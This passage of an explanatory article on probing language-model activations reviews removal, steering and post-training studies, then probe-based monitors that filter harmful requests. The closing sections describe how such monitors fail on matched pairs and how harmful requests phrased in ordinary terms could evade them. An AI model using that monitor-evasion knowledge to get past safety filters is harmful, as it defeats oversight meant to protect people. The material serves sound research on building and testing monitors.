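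Varying warmth independently of the concept also leaves other correlates in place. Messages that imply a wish for criticism may tend to mention strangers, work or high stakes, whether they are warm or neutral. No finite set of tests can rule out every correlate, but a paper can reasonably claim that its probe detects intent rather than warmth, or truth rather than plausibility, and should name the alternatives it has tested.

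For some concepts, it makes little sense to require researchers to rule out every correlate. If the sender never states a wish, any reader would infer it from the stakes and the audience. A probe that tracks a combination of these cues may be tracking the model's inference. To show that, the researcher would need messages with the same stakes and audience but different wishes, such as one about a portfolio piece that the sender has already submitted and only wants to celebrate.

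### Removing the information

Even a probe that reads the right concept does not show that the model uses it. Two papers from 2021, both cited in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, made this distinction central to the debate about probing. Ravichander and colleagues probed models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, looking for verb tense and whether the subject and object were singular or plural. They found that models can encode these properties even when the task doesn't require them. Elazar and colleagues proposed a test for use, called amnesic probing, and applied it to BERT. The researcher removes the information from the activations and checks whether the model gets worse at its task.

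The simplest removal subtracts from each activation the part that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − ((w · h)/(w · w)) w

After this step, w · h′ is zero for every text, so the probe gives them all the same score. In the invented example from the first section, w was (1.5, −1) and the activations for the true and false statements were (2.0, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6). The removal changes the first to about (0.85, 1.27) and leaves the second unchanged, and both now score −1.0. The two activations still differ, so a new probe could separate them along another direction. The researcher therefore fits a second probe, removes its direction as well, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance.

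Removing many directions can damage a model whatever they contain, so the experiment needs a control that removes the same number of random directions. If removing the probe's directions lowers performance much more than the control does, the model probably relied on something in them. Elazar and colleagues found that the properties probes detected most accurately were not reliably the ones whose removal did the most damage.

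Both outcomes of a removal experiment can mislead. If performance doesn't change, the model may have used a copy of the information that a linear probe can't detect, or one stored at another token. If performance falls, the removal may have taken out a correlate along with the concept. In the notation of the cue argument, suppose the concept and a cue always agree, so every activation is c(u + v) and the probe's direction is u + v. Removing that direction removes both the concept and the cue, so the model's performance would fall even if it had used only the cue. A removal experiment on templated text therefore has the same confounds as the templates, and researchers should run it on text in which the concept and its likely correlates don't always agree.

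According to *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Tucker and colleagues found that erasing information a probe had identified could change a model's behaviour in predictable ways, but not consistently across models or probes.

### Syntax probes across 32 models

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* tested whether models with better probe scores for syntax also behave better, as one might expect if models used what probes read. Its probes predicted the dependencies between words in a sentence, such as the link between a verb and its subject. The researchers fitted the probes on the Penn Treebank, a collection of human-written sentences, and applied them unchanged to the templated sentences of *BLiMP*. This reverses the usual transfer test, and the probes passed, scoring in a similar range on both kinds of text.

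Probe scores barely predicted the models' behaviour. Across the 32 models, differences in score explained at most about 5% of the variation in overall *BLiMP* accuracy for any of the three types of probe, and none of these relationships was statistically significant. When the researchers analysed 13 grammatical phenomena separately, two of the probes predicted accuracy on one of them, the agreement between words like "himself" and the nouns they refer to. A control probe, trained only to recover similarities in word meaning, predicted accuracy on a different grammatical task about equally well, so the researchers treat isolated successes with caution.

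They also looked inside each model at four difficult types of sentence. For each sentence, they recorded whether the probe had found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model had preferred the grammatical version. In three of the four types, these two outcomes matched in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models. Two unrelated outcomes that each succeed 60% of the time would match in 52% of cases.

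The researchers go too far in saying that their result pre-empts the question of whether models use the probed information. If all 32 models carried the necessary syntax and used it equally well, differences in probe scores would not explain differences in accuracy. The comparison between models would then be uninformative for the same reason that reliability is low when models hardly differ. The sentence-level results are harder to explain this way, but they are still correlations, and a probe that recovers a linguist's diagram of a sentence may be reading a different form of the information from the one the model uses. The study does establish that a high probe score, even one that survives transfer, can't replace a behavioural test.

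### Steering towards the sender's intention

Steering adds information instead of removing it. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes its reply, and checks whether the reply changes as predicted.

Kwon measured how often a model refrained from offering feedback to people who only wanted recognition. Qwen2.5-3B refrained in 65% of its replies, although a probe could read the senders' intention perfectly. Steering towards recognition raised the rate to 98% in that model, from 60% to 95% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57% to 85% in Llama-3.1-8B. The other three models already refrained in 82% to 93% of their replies, so there was little to improve. The steering direction came entirely from templates, but it also worked on the hand-written messages.

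The best layers for reading and steering differed. In the smaller Qwen model, the probe's accuracy was 1.00 at layer 24, but steering there left the model's behaviour almost unchanged, at 67%. With steering at layer 28, the figure reached 100%. Kwon interprets this as a gap between where the model carries the intention and where the intention begins to affect the reply. Kwon also notes that the same order might appear for information that the model does act on, but did not test such a case.

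To check that the direction itself mattered, Kwon also steered with 48 random directions of the same length. On 24 messages, the smaller Qwen model gave feedback in 17 replies when steered towards criticism and in 3 when steered towards recognition, a difference of 14. The largest difference for a random direction was 13. For Qwen2.5-7B, the learned direction produced a difference of 16, and the largest random difference was 15. The learned direction therefore had a larger effect than every random one in both models, but only by one reply, so steering with large random vectors can also change this behaviour considerably.

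Steering also suppressed feedback that people had asked for. In the two smaller Qwen models, the share of requests for criticism that got any feedback fell from about 80% to about 10%. Kwon argues that the direction doesn't simply turn feedback on or off, because it is nearly at right angles to a direction fitted on whether replies contained feedback. But at this strength, steering came close to simply turning feedback off in these two models. In Llama, requested feedback fell less, from 68% to 42%, which is better evidence that the direction distinguishes the two kinds of sender.

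Kwon's third contrast is between senders who want support and senders who want help. Probes could read this intention in all six models. But when Kwon steered two of them, random directions changed the number of unsolicited solutions as much as the learned direction did, and Kwon claims only that the intention is readable.

Neither result shows whether the models use the sender's intention without steering. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to the direction when researchers add it. Without steering, replies from the three models that improved often did not follow the intention, which is evidence that a model can carry information without acting on it. Removing the direction would test more directly whether it contributed to the replies that did follow the intention.

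### Different directions for reading and steering

When steering fails, the fault may also lie with the direction. Suppose that an activation has two entries, that the concept c affects only the first, and that both contain the same random noise n:

h = (c + n, n)

The best probe has w = (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry cancels the noise and leaves c. But adding w to an activation also changes the second entry, which the concept never affects, so later layers may not respond as they would to a real change in c. The difference between the class averages points along (1, 0). It is a worse probe because it doesn't cancel the noise, but it matches how the concept changes the activations.

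Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes, using the formula

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes, Σ describes how the activations vary within a class, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the formula corrects strongly for that variation, as the best probe does in the example. As λ grows, w approaches the difference between the two averages. Pushing activations further along a direction can make the direction look more effective because it disrupts the model more, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

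The study covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. But in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of averages than to the best probe. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of averages did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them did better than either. That gain mostly disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

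Steering with a probe's weights may therefore have no effect because the weights are a poor direction for steering, even if the model uses the concept. This could explain Kwon's null result on support and help. In Kwon's main comparison, however, steering succeeded with the logistic regression weights at layer 30 and failed with the difference of averages at layer 24. Kwon changed both the method and the layer, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

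### The same reading with different answers

Training can also change what a model does with information while a probe's score stays much the same. Laubrock compared six models before and after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The task was to identify whether a text came from a person or an AI. Probes did this well on all six models, with a median AUROC above 0.99 on summaries of textbook chapters. The models' own answers were often near chance, and post-training made them worse on average and in 14 of 18 comparisons.

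For the textbook summaries, the AUROC of the answers from Apertus 1.5, an open 8-billion-parameter model, fell from 0.62 before post-training to 0.49 after its first stage. Laubrock traced this change by copying activations from the earlier version of the model into the later one. Halfway through the network, copying them at the question that follows the text restored the earlier performance (0.61), but copying them at the tokens of the text did not help (0.47). By that depth, the difference lay mainly in how the model used the text when answering. In this model's lower layers, the text's own activations also contributed to the change.

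Unlike judgements about authorship, judgements about negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" improved after post-training. Several models went from answering badly to answering well, although probes classified the statements as true or false almost perfectly in every model both before and after post-training. The probe scores alone would not have revealed the decline on authorship or the improvement on negation.

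The authorship results are weaker evidence of what models know, because a classifier that counted words did as well as the probes. That comparison matters less for the negated statements, because the true and false versions of each statement differ only in the country they name.

Laubrock also fine-tuned a model on about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts. Its answers improved on newspaper segments and textbook summaries but became inverted on the chats, where they followed the scores of a probe fitted on news. The model had apparently learned to use a feature that correlates positively with machine authorship in news but negatively in chats. Evidence that a model uses a direction is therefore not enough to establish that the direction represents the concept.

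### When reading is enough

A developer who wants to monitor a model can reply that it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information a probe detects. A tool that sorts incoming requests has to be right about the requests it receives, and it can rely on a correlate of the concept if the two reliably occur together in those requests. The probes that McKenzie and colleagues propose as a low-compute first filter for high-stakes conversations can be judged by this standard.

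This reply is correct for tools that classify the text a model receives. But if it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information, a probe is only preferable to a classifier that reads just the text if it is more accurate, cheaper or faster. The reply fails for tools meant to predict what the model will do, such as whether it is about to give a false answer. Laubrock's models encoded the truth of negated statements whether or not their answers reflected it, so these tools need evidence that their scores are linked to the model's behaviour.

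A monitoring tool also needs a threshold that works, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee one. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) fitted probes on openly harmful requests and ordinary instructions, then applied them unchanged to 70 matched pairs that language models had written and Schwarz had reviewed. Each pair contained a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. Across the five models tested, the AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the openly harmful requests and ordinary instructions to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the matched pairs.

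The harmful request still scored higher than the harmless one in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a filter has to use one threshold for all topics. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 4 in one pair, and 3 and 2 in another. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also blocks the harmless one that scores 4. With thresholds set on the broad data, Schwarz's probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but blocked between 69% and 99% of the legitimate ones, including 69 of 70 for the Llama model.

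Even with new thresholds chosen on the matched pairs, the original probes had an error rate of 23% to 33%, averaged over the two classes. New probes trained on the matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models where Schwarz tried this, so the information was readable and the original probes had missed it. The original probes rarely blocked the safe prompts in XSTest, so a probe can pass one test that uses alarming but harmless text and still fail another.

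A small transfer set also can't establish that false alarms are rare. A probe that raises no false alarms on 100 harmless texts could still have a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, by the exact interval used earlier for a perfect score. If it raises none on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, the upper limit is 1.5%, or 15,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. The developer would need about 3,700 harmless texts with no false alarms to bring the limit down to 0.1%. Those texts would also have to come from the tool's own traffic, because the rate depends on how many legitimate requests resemble harmful ones.

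The developer has to repeat these checks when the model changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* applied each probe to a later reasoning model trained from the original. On OR-Bench, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.042. But the probes now flagged 38% to 68% of benign, harmful-sounding prompts, compared with 29% to 42% in the original models. A developer who monitored only the AUROC would have missed the increase in false alarms.

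People may also change their requests in response to the tool. Schwarz tested fixed requests and makes no claim about users who adapt. If a probe responds partly to how dangerous a request sounds, someone with a harmful aim can try to phrase the request in ordinary terms. To measure how well the tool detects such requests, the developer needs harmful requests written to avoid detection, and a random sample of everyday text will contain few of them.
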